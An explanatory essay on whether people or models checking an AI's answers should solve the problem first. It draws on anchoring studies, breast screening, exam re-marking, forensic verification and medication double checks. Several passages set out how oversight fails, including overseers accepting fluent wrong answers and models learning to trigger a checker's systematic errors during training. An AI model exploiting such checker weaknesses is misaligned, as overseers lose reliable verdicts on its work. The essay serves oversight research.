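# Should overseers solve the problem themselves before looking at an AI's proposed answer?

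## What solving first means and the argument for it

People and programs check many of AI systems' answers. For example, a paid rater marks a chatbot's reply as accurate or inaccurate, or a second AI model grades the output of the first. The overseer is the person or AI model that decides whether to accept an AI's answer. The proposed answer is that AI's output, including any reasoning that comes with it.

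An overseer can read the proposed answer and look for faults, or first work out an answer of their own and then compare the two. This choice is a small part of research on scalable oversight, which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. The same choice arises in hospitals whenever one person checks a drug dose that another has prepared, and some of the clearest definitions come from there.

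### One price, two checkers

A shop raises a price by 20% and later lowers it by 20%. A customer asks an AI system how the final price compares with the original. The system answers that the price is unchanged because the two changes cancel.

One checker starts by reading this. The explanation is short and sounds right. The checker looks for a fault, confirms that both changes are 20% and run in opposite directions, finds nothing wrong and approves.

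Another checker solves the problem before seeing the answer, starting with a price of 100. A rise of 20% makes it 120. A fall of 20% then takes off 24, a fifth of 120, and leaves 96. The checker writes down 96, opens the proposed answer and finds a difference of 4 to explain. The difference arises because the second 20% applies to a larger number than the first. In general, raising a price by a fraction *r* and then lowering it by the same fraction multiplies it by (1 + *r*)(1 − *r*) = 1 − *r*², which is always less than 1.

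The first checker could have done the same sum, and a careful reader might well have tried it with a real price. The case for solving first is therefore a claim about what overseers tend to do with an answer in front of them, and it may hold for some overseers and tasks but not others.

### Definitions

In solve-first oversight, the overseer records its own answer before seeing the proposed one, then compares the two. In review-first oversight, the overseer starts by reading the proposed answer and looking for faults in it.

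The first definition requires the overseer to record an answer because an unrecorded one can drift towards the AI's once the overseer sees it, and nobody will notice. "Seeing" covers the AI's conclusion, any hint of it, and the AI's reasoning. An overseer who never compares the two answers has not checked anything. Neither definition concerns diligence, since a review-first overseer may spend a day on a proof and a solve-first overseer may spend ten seconds on a sum.

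The closest existing practice to solving first is the independent double check in hospitals. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), gives the example of a pharmacist who calculates a chemotherapy dose and prepares the syringe. A nurse then goes back to the order, recalculates the dose without knowing the pharmacist's result, and only then compares the figure with the product. A colleague who holds up a syringe and says "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" spoils the check by supplying the answer. The need for independence is evidently not obvious to practitioners. ISMP cites a 2016 study in which only a quarter of them regarded it as essential to a double check, while three-quarters preferred to do the check together.

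### What solving first is not

A quick guess made before seeing the AI's answer, which experimenters often collect, is not a solution. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had non-experts set a probability slider on two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language, before showing them a language model's answer. The slider recorded which way participants leaned, but it gave them no working to compare with the model's reasoning.

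Guessing can even do harm. In the price example, the tempting guess is "about the same", which is also the AI's mistake. A checker who made that guess first would see that the two answers agree and approve the AI's answer with more confidence.

Stopping halfway also exposes an overseer to anchoring, the pull of a value or answer seen early on a later judgement. The term comes from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), which argues that people often estimate by starting from an initial value and adjusting it too little. That value can be one they produced themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 in the first group and 512 in the second, and the correct answer is 40,320. On their account,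 the students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated, so those who began with the small numbers gave lower estimates. An overseer's own unfinished calculation can act as an anchor in the same way, so solving first means carrying the work through to an answer.

Telling overseers to think critically differs from having them solve the problem first, because it addresses their state of mind but leaves the order of their work unchanged. The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on a system's output, but it lets them read that output first. It begins to apply to some high-risk systems in December 2027 and to others in August 2028. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) includes, among its remedies for over-reliance, forcing an independent judgement before the recommendation appears. It also includes requiring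 a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, which may be a good idea but still allows overseers to read the answer first.

Finally, a second reader who knows the first reader's verdict is not solving first. NursingCenter (2019), in a review of studies on double-checking medication, separates "independent" checks, in which neither person knows the other's result, from "primed" ones. Only three of the reviewed studies made this distinction. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Understanding when a check adds value to medication processes* also requires, in its definition of an independent second check, that the checker not know the colleague's result.

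Two people can check an AI's proposed answer without knowing each other's verdict and still not be independent of the AI, because both begin by reading its answer. This is review-first oversight carried out twice. The AI Act's rule for certain biometric systems permits this. It requires at least two competent people to separately verify an identification the system has already made before anyone acts on it.

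### What a wrong verdict does

A check can fail by approving a wrong answer (false acceptance), as the first checker did with the price, or by refusing a correct one (false rejection). Solve-first oversight can cause false rejections, because an overseer who mistakenly writes down 94 may then refuse a correct 96.

Both errors matter in training, where the verdicts become feedback. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a question, a checker scores each one, and the training procedure makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of what happens when the checker errs, shows how to calculate the effect on this feedback. Let *a* be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and *b* the share of correct answers that it rejects. If acceptance scores 1 and rejection 0, a correct answer scores 1 −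 *b* on average and a wrong answer scores *a*, so correct answers have an advantage of 1 − *a* − *b*. An overseer who accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones leaves an advantage of 0.6, compared with 1 for a perfect checker. If the advantage is zero, the feedback contains no information about correctness, and below zero it favours wrong answers.

This treats all the errors as random, but some are not. Gupta and Joshi call an error systematic when a feature of the answer, such as a particular word or layout, causes it. A model can learn to trigger systematic errors, but not random ones. The worry with review-first oversight is that if overseers approve wrong answers because the explanations read smoothly, training will reinforce smoothness. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, similarly warn that unreliable feedback from human raters may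 reward behaviour that only looks good on the surface.

Once a model is in use, a false acceptance has a more direct effect. The shop prints the wrong price, for example, or the patient receives the wrong dose. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that someone or something has to catch harmful behaviour before it spreads through training, evaluation and deployment.

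Anchoring is one possible reason a visible answer would make false acceptance more likely. Two others, often mentioned alongside it, are automation bias and confirmation bias. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a formal definition that covers errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the machine failed to detect it, and errors of commission, where they follow a recommendation they should not have followed. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians who give too much weight to findings that support their presumed diagnosis and ignore findings that refute it.

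These biases are easy to confuse, but the price example shows how they differ. Under anchoring, a checker might sense that the price has fallen and still put it at 99. Under automation bias, the checker approves the answer because computers are good at sums. Under confirmation bias, the checker comes to believe that the changes cancel, takes the fact that +20 and −20 add up to zero as confirmation, and never tries an actual price. Solving first may not work equally well against all three. Hiding the proposed answer keeps it from acting as an anchor while it is hidden, but the overseer will trust machines just as much when the answer appears.

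### The argument in five premises

The argument for solving first runs as follows.

1. Seeing a proposed answer pulls the overseer's judgement towards it.
2. Committing to an answer first reduces that pull.
3. The overseer's errors differ enough from the AI's for a comparison to expose them.
4. When the two answers disagree, the overseer usually settles on the right one.
5. The overseer can solve the problem at an acceptable cost.

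If all five premises hold, overseers should solve the problem first. The case for solving it at all rests on the claims about errors and disagreements, but the case for solving it first also depends on the claims that seeing an answer biases overseers and that committing to their own answer first reduces that bias. If overseers judged just as well with the AI's answer in view, they might still have good reason to solve the problem, since their own answer would give them something to compare with it. But the order would not matter, because an unbiased overseer could read "unchanged", set it aside and still compute 96.

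If an AI is usually right, its answer is evidence, and a sensible overseer gives it weight. The argument for solving first therefore requires that seeing the answer sways overseers more than the AI's reliability warrants, or keeps them from noticing evidence of a mistake. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* proposes that a fluent and coherent recommendation reduces the effort people put into generating an alternative, which makes them more likely to accept the recommendation uncritically. The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* considers a common arrangement in which an AI judge scores an output and a human corrects the score. It argues that a person who sees the AI's answer before forming an opinion does not judge independently.

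Researchers on human-computer interaction use the term cognitive forcing for an approach based on the idea that commitment helps. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes cognitive forcing functions as measures that interrupt automatic acceptance, by withholding information or by making users commit to a judgement before they see the AI's recommendation. That judgement can be a guess, so a result about cognitive forcing is not necessarily a result about solving first. Recording an answer also doesn't stop an overseer from abandoning it. The overseer who wrote 96 can read that the changes cancel, feel foolish and cross it out.

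Comparison exposes an error only where the two answers differ. If the overseer also thinks that the changes cancel, the answers match and the mistake goes unnoticed. ISMP distinguishes errors that arise inside one person, such as a slip in calculating a dose, from errors that arise from the surroundings, such as a badly designed label. A second person will rarely make the same slip but can be misled by the same label. Similarly, a badly worded question could mislead both an AI and its overseer, or the two could share a misconception that the AI learned from human writing. Shi and colleagues state that a person and an AI working together can do better than either alone only if their errors differ and there is some way to exploit the difference.

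Adjudication exploits it by deciding which answer stands when the overseer and the AI disagree. The argument for solving first depends on this step. An overseer who always defers to the AI gains nothing by solving the problem, because it accepts the same answers it would have accepted anyway. If it never defers, it is only as accurate as it would be alone and loses whatever the AI knew better. Adjudication is easy in the price example, because anyone can follow the three numbers and see where the cancelling argument fails, but there may be no such demonstration for a disputed diagnosis.

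The argument for solving first assumes that the overseer can solve the problem and that doing so is worth the time. Scalable oversight concerns systems that may be better than their overseers at the task, so an overseer's honest attempt may produce a wrong answer or none. Even when the overseer can solve the problem, it may not be worth the time, because reading an answer is often much quicker than producing one. Even ISMP, which defends independent double checks, wants hospitals to limit them to a select few high-risk tasks, vulnerable patients and dangerous drugs, because staff without enough time will do them badly.

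## How a known answer affects expert reviewers

Research on whether seeing an answer sways the person checking it began long before AI oversight. Studies in breast screening, exam marking and forensic science have compared reviewers who knew the first expert's verdict with reviewers who did not. Those who know the verdict agree with it more often, sometimes several times as often. There is much less evidence that knowing it makes them less accurate, and most of that evidence comes from breast screening.

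### Why an answer might sway a reviewer

Explanations of anchoring differ on whether the order of work should matter. Suppose a builder estimates that a job will take 30 weeks, and a surveyor who checks the estimate would have said 45 without seeing it.

Tversky and Kahneman argued that anchoring happens because people adjust too little from the figure they start with. If so, the surveyor starts at the builder's figure of 30 and stops at 35. Working out 45 before hearing the builder's figure should prevent this. But the surveyor's own 45 can then act as an anchor, so the surveyor may move too little towards the builder's figure when the builder is right.

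Another explanation is that reviewers search selectively for evidence that supports the answer they were given. A surveyor who asks whether the job could take 30 weeks will think of reasons why it could, such as the experienced crew, and may never think of the supplier who always delivers late. If so, the damage happens while the surveyor is gathering evidence, and an answer heard before looking at the plans should do more harm than the same answer heard afterwards. A list of tasks written before hearing the answer should give some protection, because the late supplier's delivery would already be on it.

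The surveyor may also defer to the builder because the builder has built forty houses and dislikes arguments. Deference depends more on who gave the answer than on when the surveyor saw it, so solving the problem first would help little unless someone else sees the surveyor's own figure of 45. If deference fully explained the effect of a known answer, an arbitrary number would not sway anyone.

### The same number before and after the evidence

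In a preregistered experiment, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026, *Bias by Necessity*) tested whether it matters when people see an anchor, here a number deliberately set much too high or much too low. They asked 289 people recruited online to make eight estimates, including the length of the Nile and the top speed of a penguin. One group saw the anchor, then read some background information, then gave an estimate. The other group read the background first and saw the anchor just before estimating.

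The researchers calculated an anchoring index by dividing the distance between the estimate and the anchor by the distance between the true value and the anchor. An index of 0 means the person repeated the anchor, and a correct estimate scores 1. The average was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came after the background. If the true value were 1,000 and the anchor 200, these averages would correspond to estimates of 608 and 744.

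Wu and colleagues report an effect size of *d* = 0.52, where *d* is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. But the averages and spreads they give imply a *d* of about 0.79, and their test statistic implies about 0.76. The direction of the result is not in doubt, but either value would be above the range of 0.35 to 0.55 that their theory predicted.

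The result fits selective search, because people who already had a number in mind may have let it influence how they read the background. It also fits insufficient adjustment, if people who read the background first had begun to form their own estimate. Deference explains it poorly, since nobody had a reason to trust the anchor. But every participant saw the anchor before answering, so the experiment shows an advantage to reading the evidence before seeing an answer, not to solving the problem first. The participants were also laypeople answering trivia questions.

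In a follow-up, 175 people had to remember a two-digit or a six-digit number while they made their estimates. The order of presentation mattered more when the number had six digits, and more for people with a low working-memory capacity (*d* = 0.61 in the lowest third, 0.24 in the highest). A busy or distracted reviewer may therefore have more to gain from seeing the evidence first.

### Second readings of mammograms

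In breast screening, a reader examines a mammogram and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. European guidelines recommend two readers for each woman, and the second may or may not see the first reader's decision. A second reader who can't see it must judge the mammogram independently, so breast screening is the largest available test of something close to solving the problem before seeing a proposed answer.

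From July 2009 to July 2011, a screening programme in the south of the Netherlands alternated monthly between hiding the first reader's verdict from the second reader and showing it, over 87,487 mammograms. It recalled every woman whom either reader wanted to recall. Screening caught 83% of cancers in the months when the verdict was hidden and 76% when it was visible, with cancers that came to light later counted as missed. When the verdict was hidden, the programme found 0.9 more cancers and recalled 4.4 more women per 1,000 screened. The difference in the number of cancers found could be due to chance (*p* = 0.14), but the difference in the share caught probably is not (*p* = 0.01).

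Readers who only became more willing to recall women would also find more cancers, but the added cases would be less and less likely to be cancer. The extra Dutch recalls do not look especially weak, since roughly one in five revealed a cancer, close to the 22% or 23% for all recalls.

Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, found only this one earlier study that directly compared the two arrangements in a screening programme. Their own study covers 1.1 million women at 43 English centres, where a third reader or a panel decides when the two readers disagree. Hiding the first verdict from the second reader made no difference to the share of cancers caught and was associated with slightly fewer recalls.

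| | Netherlands, verdict hidden | Netherlands, verdict visible | England, verdict hidden | England, verdict visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 3.3% | 2.8% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Cancers that screening caught | 83% | 76% | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22% | 23% | 22.1% | 20.6% |

False alarms rose in one country and fell in the other. How each country handles disagreements between readers probably explains much of this difference. Under the Dutch rule, a second reader who copies a recall changes nothing, because the woman goes for tests anyway. Copying matters only when the first reader has given the all-clear, and then it can lead to a missed cancer. In England, copying a recall does matter, because a case that both readers recall usually skips arbitration, where a third reader might have dismissed it.

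English readers did copy recalls. Among women attending their first screening, the second reader agreed with a recall 74.7% of the time when the first reader's decision was visible and 69.8% when it was hidden. Cooper and colleagues call this alliterative bias, after a radiologists' term for repeating an earlier reader's mistake. They found no sign that readers copied an all-clear. When the first reader had given an all-clear, the second reader recalled 2.32% of women if the decision was visible and 2.33% if it was hidden. This seems to conflict with the Dutch result, which is hard to explain unless some readers there did go along with an all-clear.

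The English figures are also less reliable than their size suggests, because most centres used only one of the arrangements. First readers recalled 5.09% of women at the times and places where second readers worked blind, and 5.35% elsewhere, even though first readers never have an earlier verdict to copy. Some of the difference must therefore come from the centres, their staff or their patients, or from first readers behaving differently when a colleague will see their verdict. However, Cooper and colleagues found a similar reduction in recalls at the six centres that used both arrangements.

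The monthly alternation protects the Dutch study from most of this, but the study may still understate the effect of seeing the first reader's decision before making one's own. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* describes earlier Dutch practice, in which second readers tried to make their own decision before looking at the first reader's. If readers in the later study did the same when the first decision was visible, the study compared compulsory independence with voluntary independence.

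The Dutch researchers later had a third radiologist retrospectively settle the disagreements, which accounted for 57% of recalls when the first verdict was hidden and 29% when it was visible. With hidden verdicts, arbitration would have lowered the share of cancers caught from 83% to 76%, the same as with visible verdicts and no arbitration. The arbitrator would have dismissed many of the additional cancers that the independent readers had found. With arbitration in both conditions, the share caught was still higher with hidden verdicts, at 76% against 72.7%, but Cooper and colleagues point out that nobody tested that difference statistically.

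### Marks already on the script

An examiner who re-marks a script can see the first examiner's marks and comments unless somebody removes them. Murphy (1979), in *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them*, had two senior examiners re-mark photocopies of the same 200 scripts, half of which still carried the original marks and comments. Removing the marks and comments considerably changed how closely the two examiners' marks agreed with the original ones.

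Vidal Rodeiro (2007), in *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, repeated the comparison with 200 scripts in Classical Greek and 200 in English literature and writing, all from exams for 16-year-olds in England. In Greek, marked out of 60, experienced examiners differed from the original mark by an average of 1.97 marks when they marked blind and 0.67 when they could see it. In English, marked out of 40, the average differences were 5.64 and 1.84. Examiners marking blind matched the original mark exactly on about 3% of the English scripts, and those who could see it matched it on about 36%.

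*Examiners' annotations* reports a suggestion by the psychologist Donald Laming that earlier annotations sway examiners where the mark scheme leaves them uncertain. This fits the greater effect in English, because examiners meet more of that uncertainty in an essay than in a translation.

These studies measure only agreement between examiners, because an essay has no true mark to compare with. They do not show that the examiners who saw the marks were wrong, and they cannot separate unfairly harsh marks from unfairly generous ones. Vidal Rodeiro suggests a kinder explanation, that the second examiner sees why the first awarded a mark and is happy to agree.

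Some of the study's other figures support the more charitable interpretation. A third examiner had also marked every script blind. In English, this examiner's marks correlated at 0.74 with those of the experienced examiners who could see the original mark, and at 0.68 with those of the experienced examiners who could not. The difference in Greek was tiny but in the same direction. A mark that combines two people's opinions may well be better than a mark based on one, but it is a worse check because it hides the disagreement. In English, 51.5% of the experienced examiners' blind marks differed enough from the original to need a principal examiner's decision, compared with 11.5% of the marks they gave when they could see the original.

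The same tension arises when an AI judge scores an answer and a person corrects the score. Seeing the AI's score could help the person reach a good final score, but to find out how often the AI scores badly, the person needs to score the answer before seeing the AI's score.

### Fingerprints and bullets

Forensic examiners compare a trace from a crime scene, such as a fingerprint or a fired bullet, with a reference from a known person or gun. They often know things about the case that hint at the answer. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners re-examined prints they had judged before, after researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition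 decisions* describes another experiment, in which examiners who heard that a match had been a mistake tended to change their own earlier finding of a match to a non-match or to "cannot decide". The same article cites a review that found an influence of confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

A reviewer who knows a colleague's verdict has the answer itself, not just a hint such as a confession. In most forensic laboratories, a second examiner verifies the first examiner's conclusion, often already knowing what it was. *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison casework* (2020) compared this kind of review with blind review in real casework. The odds that the two examiners disagreed about the strength of the evidence were about five times higher when the second worked blind. Examiners of higher status also had a large influence on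 the outcome of discussions, which suggests that others deferred to them. As with the exam scripts, the study measured agreement, and nobody knows which examiners were right.

Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, argue that laboratories should abandon verification by examiners who know the first examiner's conclusion, because it tends to reinforce errors and gives a false impression of corroboration. They also say that researchers urgently need to establish how well blind verification works. Their own evidence mostly concerns how examiners make the initial errors. In a 2023 proficiency test, none of the four bullets in question came from the reference gun, yet 22% of examiners reported at least one match. When a professional body asked some of them why, one recurring explanation was that they had treated a lack of disagreement between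 two bullets as sufficient agreement. An overseer who reviews an AI's answer without solving the problem first, and approves it because they find no fault, makes much the same mistake.

Three examiners in Rhode Island concluded that cartridge cases had come from the same gun when they had come from different types of gun. According to Scientific American, the examiners focused on a few marks that lined up and overlooked the difference between rounded and square corners, and verification by colleagues who knew the earlier conclusion made the problem worse. This one case can't show that a blind verifier would have noticed the corners, but a blind verifier would have examined the cartridge cases without knowing that anyone had declared a match.

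Fingerprint examination gives clearer evidence of what an independent second look can catch. In the data from *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, when one examiner wrongly decided that two prints came from different fingers, a second examiner working independently would repeat the mistake about 19% of the time. The other 81% of these mistakes would come to light as disagreements if somebody looked into them.

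Fingerprint examiners also use a form of early commitment. In the study *Measuring What Latent Fingerprint Examiners Consider Sufficient Information for Individualization Determinations*, examiners first saw only the print from the crime scene, marked its features and recorded whether it was clear enough to use. They then saw a reference print to compare it with. Examiners who work this way commit to a description of the evidence before seeing the reference print, although they can't decide whether the prints match until they have seen both. This makes it harder to read a feature into a smudge after noticing it in the reference print. Every examiner in the study worked in this order, so we can't tell from the results how much the order helps.

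Some forensic scientists hold that contextual information makes their conclusions more accurate, which is an argument against hiding it. Thompson examines this argument with a statistical model in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility of forensic pattern-matching evidence*. Prints from the same finger usually look more alike than prints from different fingers, but the two groups overlap, so every examiner needs a threshold of similarity for declaring a match. An examiner who hears about a confession may lower the threshold, which produces more correct matches but also more false ones. According to a summary of the analysis in *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, lowering the threshold this way can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

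An overseer has to take the AI's track record into account at some point, preferably after forming a view of the problem. A fingerprint examiner can leave a suspect's confession out entirely, because the examiner's job is to report what the prints show and the court will hear about the confession separately.

### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals require independent checking more widely than anyone else, but they provide some of the weakest evidence for it, mainly because staff rarely follow the rule. Observers in a Sydney children's hospital watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses, 3,563 of which required an independent double check. Nurses did one for 36 of these (1%). In 92.5% of cases the check was primed, meaning one nurse had told the other something about what to expect.

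The primed checks made no measurable difference. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 without, counting any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (2026), a systematic review, concludes from this that checks which are not independent tend to confirm what the first nurse expects. That may be true, but the original study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show that independence helps. When double-checking was optional, there were 29 errors per 100 doses if nurses chose to do it and 37 if they did not, although nearly all of those checks were primed too. Perhaps nurses check more carefully when they have chosen to check.

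*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes why independent checks lapse. Wards lacked the staff and time for them, and many nurses thought it pointless to check a familiar medicine afresh. One said of a dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Overseers who approve the same kind of AI answer all day will presumably also come to think fresh checks are pointless.

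*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), a randomised trial, made sure the independent checks took place. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals prepared medicines in simulations that contained deliberate errors. They caught 77.7% of the errors with independent double checks and 66.3% when one nurse checked alone. Only experienced nurses benefited, catching 82.5% with the double check and 63.2% without it. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 67.0% with the double check and 73.0% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

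The trial also found social loafing, which is reduced effort by people working in pairs. Less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Overseers who solve the problem first may likewise put little effort into their own answer because they know the AI's is about to appear.

An earlier simulation, which ISMP cites in favour of double checks, gave similar results with nurses treating a case of sepsis. One nurse alone caught a dosing error 9% of the time, and two nurses caught it 33% of the time. For a wrong vial, the figures were 54% and 100%. But both simulations compared two people with one, and neither had a group that did primed checks, so the improvement could come from having a second person, regardless of what that person knew. Both also counted the errors that nurses caught, which doesn't show how often they challenged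 a correct dose.

Evidence from working hospitals is weaker still. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to say that double-checking works better than single-checking. Only one of the three good-quality studies linked double checks to fewer errors. Konwinski, Steenland and Miller studied a unit that stopped requiring independent checks for most medicines, and found no change in error rates or harm to patients (*Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit*, 2024). If few of those checks had been independent in practice, as in Sydney, the unit may have lost little protection by dropping the requirement.

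### Auditors' own estimates

Auditors face a similar choice when a company's accounts contain an estimate, such as how much of its lending will never be repaid. International and American auditing standards let the auditor test the company's method and assumptions, or develop an independent estimate and compare it with the company's. Auditors who develop their own estimate have normally seen the company's figure already, and the standards do not require anyone to hide it. "Independent" describes how the auditor arrives at the number, so an auditor who knows that the company expects to lose 4% can still move towards 4% through a series of assumptions that are each reasonable.

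### From colleagues to AI systems

Based on these studies, overseers will probably agree with an AI more often if they see its answer first. The studies provide weaker evidence about how much that matters.

A second radiologist or examiner has to do the whole task anyway, so hiding the first verdict adds little work. Vidal Rodeiro's examiners marked five or six scripts an hour whether or not they could see the original marks. But an overseer could just read the AI's answer, so solving the problem is extra work. The studies are therefore much better evidence on whether to hide an answer from someone who will solve the problem anyway than on whether the overseer should solve it at all.

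An AI's answer also usually comes with several paragraphs of reasons, whereas a radiologist who sees a colleague's verdict sees little more than "recall" or "do not recall". Those reasons could sway an overseer more than a bare verdict would, or they could reveal the mistake. The nearest parallel is an examiner's written comments, and the English scripts suggest that such comments can both suppress disagreement and improve the mark. Overseers may defer less to an AI than to a colleague, because it has no seniority and takes no offence, though they may trust it for other reasons. Only experiments with AI advice can show whether they defer to it more or less.

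The most important difference between breast screening and solve-first oversight is who compares the answers. In breast screening, the blind second reader records a verdict and a fixed rule or another person settles any disagreement, so the reader has no opportunity to back down. A solve-first overseer writes an answer, then reads the AI's and decides between them, and can still drop their own answer out of deference to the AI. An organisation that wants the protection breast screening has would need to have the overseer solve the problem first and someone else compare the answers.

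## Experiments in which people answer before seeing the AI

The second premise of the argument for solving first is that people who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's are less swayed by it. Recchia and colleagues ran the study whose subject is closest to AI oversight, although its participants researched each question after seeing the AI's answer. The study gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. Participants set a slider to show which answer they favoured, read an answer from GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, and set the slider again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final probability. GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly, and participants knew that it was right most of the time but not always.

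After doing the research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although the research should have exposed some of its mistakes. Their final answers were correct 73% or 74% of the time, depending on the group, which was no better than if they had accepted every answer GPT-4 gave. In their explanations, many treated finding nothing against the answer as a reason to believe it, which may be why their confidence rose. One wrote that "the only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct".

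One group also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. The list did not help. Experts reviewed the lists that accompanied GPT-4's wrong answers and judged that only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

In this study, participants guessed first and researched afterwards, and their guesses contained little information. The researchers measured confidence in log odds, the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer divided by the probability of the wrong one. In the group without the list, average confidence rose by 1.17 to 1.31, so it started at 0.14, a probability of about 54%, which is barely better than a coin toss. Participants did the work that might have produced a real answer only after they had seen GPT-4's. To solve the problem first, they would have needed to do the 20 minutes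 of research and write down an answer with their reasons before opening GPT-4's.

Every participant set the slider at the start, so the study can't show whether doing so gave any protection. Participants still showed confirmation bias in their later research, so making a guess first is not enough to prevent it.

### What would count as success

Answering before seeing the AI's answer could lead people to agree with the AI less often, accept fewer of its wrong answers, or give more correct final answers. Agreeing less often may not make people more accurate, because they may reject the AI's correct answers as well as its wrong ones.

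Suppose the AI is right on a share *p* of the questions, and answering first raises people's accuracy by *g* on the questions the AI gets wrong but lowers it by *h* on the rest. Their overall accuracy changes by (1 − *p*)*g* − *ph*. If the AI is right 75% of the time, answering first improves overall accuracy only if people gain more than three points on the AI's mistakes for every point they lose on its correct answers. If the AI is right 90% of the time, they must gain more than nine. The better the AI, the less likely answering first is to improve overall accuracy, even if it greatly improves accuracy on the questions the AI gets wrong.

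### Agreement with the AI

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the order of work on professionals doing a task close to their daily job. Nineteen veterinary radiologists employed by Mars, a pet healthcare company, each read 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI system estimated the probability of each finding and flagged any that reached 60%. Eleven radiologists saw this output alongside the X-ray. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing the output, and could then revise their answers. Because this second group had to do the whole task before seeing any of the AI's work, the design comes much closer to solving first than a slider does. However, every answer on the form started at "no", so a hurried radiologist could leave most of them unchanged.

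Radiologists who saw the AI's output at once reported 71% of the findings it had flagged, while those who diagnosed first reported 65%. With so few participants, this difference is only weak evidence (*p* = 0.07). Comparing findings just below and just above the AI's threshold for flagging strengthens the evidence. Findings that the AI puts at 58% and 62% should look much alike, but only the one at 62% gets a flag. Radiologists who saw the output at once reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 points. For those who diagnosed first, the jump was 15 points, from 25% to 40%.

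The flags probably explain little of the smaller jump, because the radiologists who diagnosed first rarely added a flagged finding after seeing the AI's output. More likely, the findings just above the threshold were easier to see on these X-rays. The other 13 points are a better estimate of how much a flag influenced the radiologists who saw it from the start.

Flags had hardly any such effect on findings that need immediate care. Radiologists reported 67% of these flagged findings if they saw the AI's output from the start and 65% if they diagnosed first. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing their main results. Perhaps radiologists search so carefully for life-threatening problems that a flag adds little.

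The eight radiologists who diagnosed first changed 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers after seeing the AI's. Even where their answer conflicted with the AI's, they changed it only about 5% of the time. Of the 70 changes, 65 brought the answer into line with the AI's. Diagnosing first therefore reduced agreement with the AI largely because the radiologists rarely changed their answers. This protected them from anchoring, but they made little use of the AI's output.

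The radiologists saw only flags and probabilities, without reasons. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department (DBMI), describes research on the effect of such reasons. Physicians and laypeople both deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgement. Physicians deferred especially strongly when a language model's explanation came first. Digital Health Insights (2026) describes what appears to be the same study, in which primary care physicians and laypeople judged images of skin lesions. If explanations do increase deference, the veterinary radiologists' results may understate how much an overseer would defer after first reading a fluent written answer.

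An AI's answer can still influence people who have already solved the problem themselves. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI's estimate in view. Their final estimates depended almost as much on the AI's estimate as on their own earlier one. On average, the final estimate was 4.4 points higher for every 10-point increase in the AI's estimate, and 5.5 points higher for every 10-point increase in the expert's earlier estimate. For the half of the images shown with a ten-second countdown, the two figures were 4.8 and 5.0.

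The pathologists are very unlikely to have remembered 20 separate percentages after two weeks, and they did not have their earlier answers in front of them when they saw the AI's. The study is therefore better evidence of how much the AI influenced them than of the effect of committing to an answer first. It also had no group that saw the AI's estimate first.

### False acceptances

Agreeing with an AI is a problem for oversight when the AI is wrong. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed cases with advice from a language model. Those given error-free advice scored 84.9%, and those given advice containing errors scored 73.3%, even though all of them had trained in using AI. The trial did not vary whether physicians answered before seeing the advice, so it does not show whether answering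 first would prevent the harm from wrong advice.

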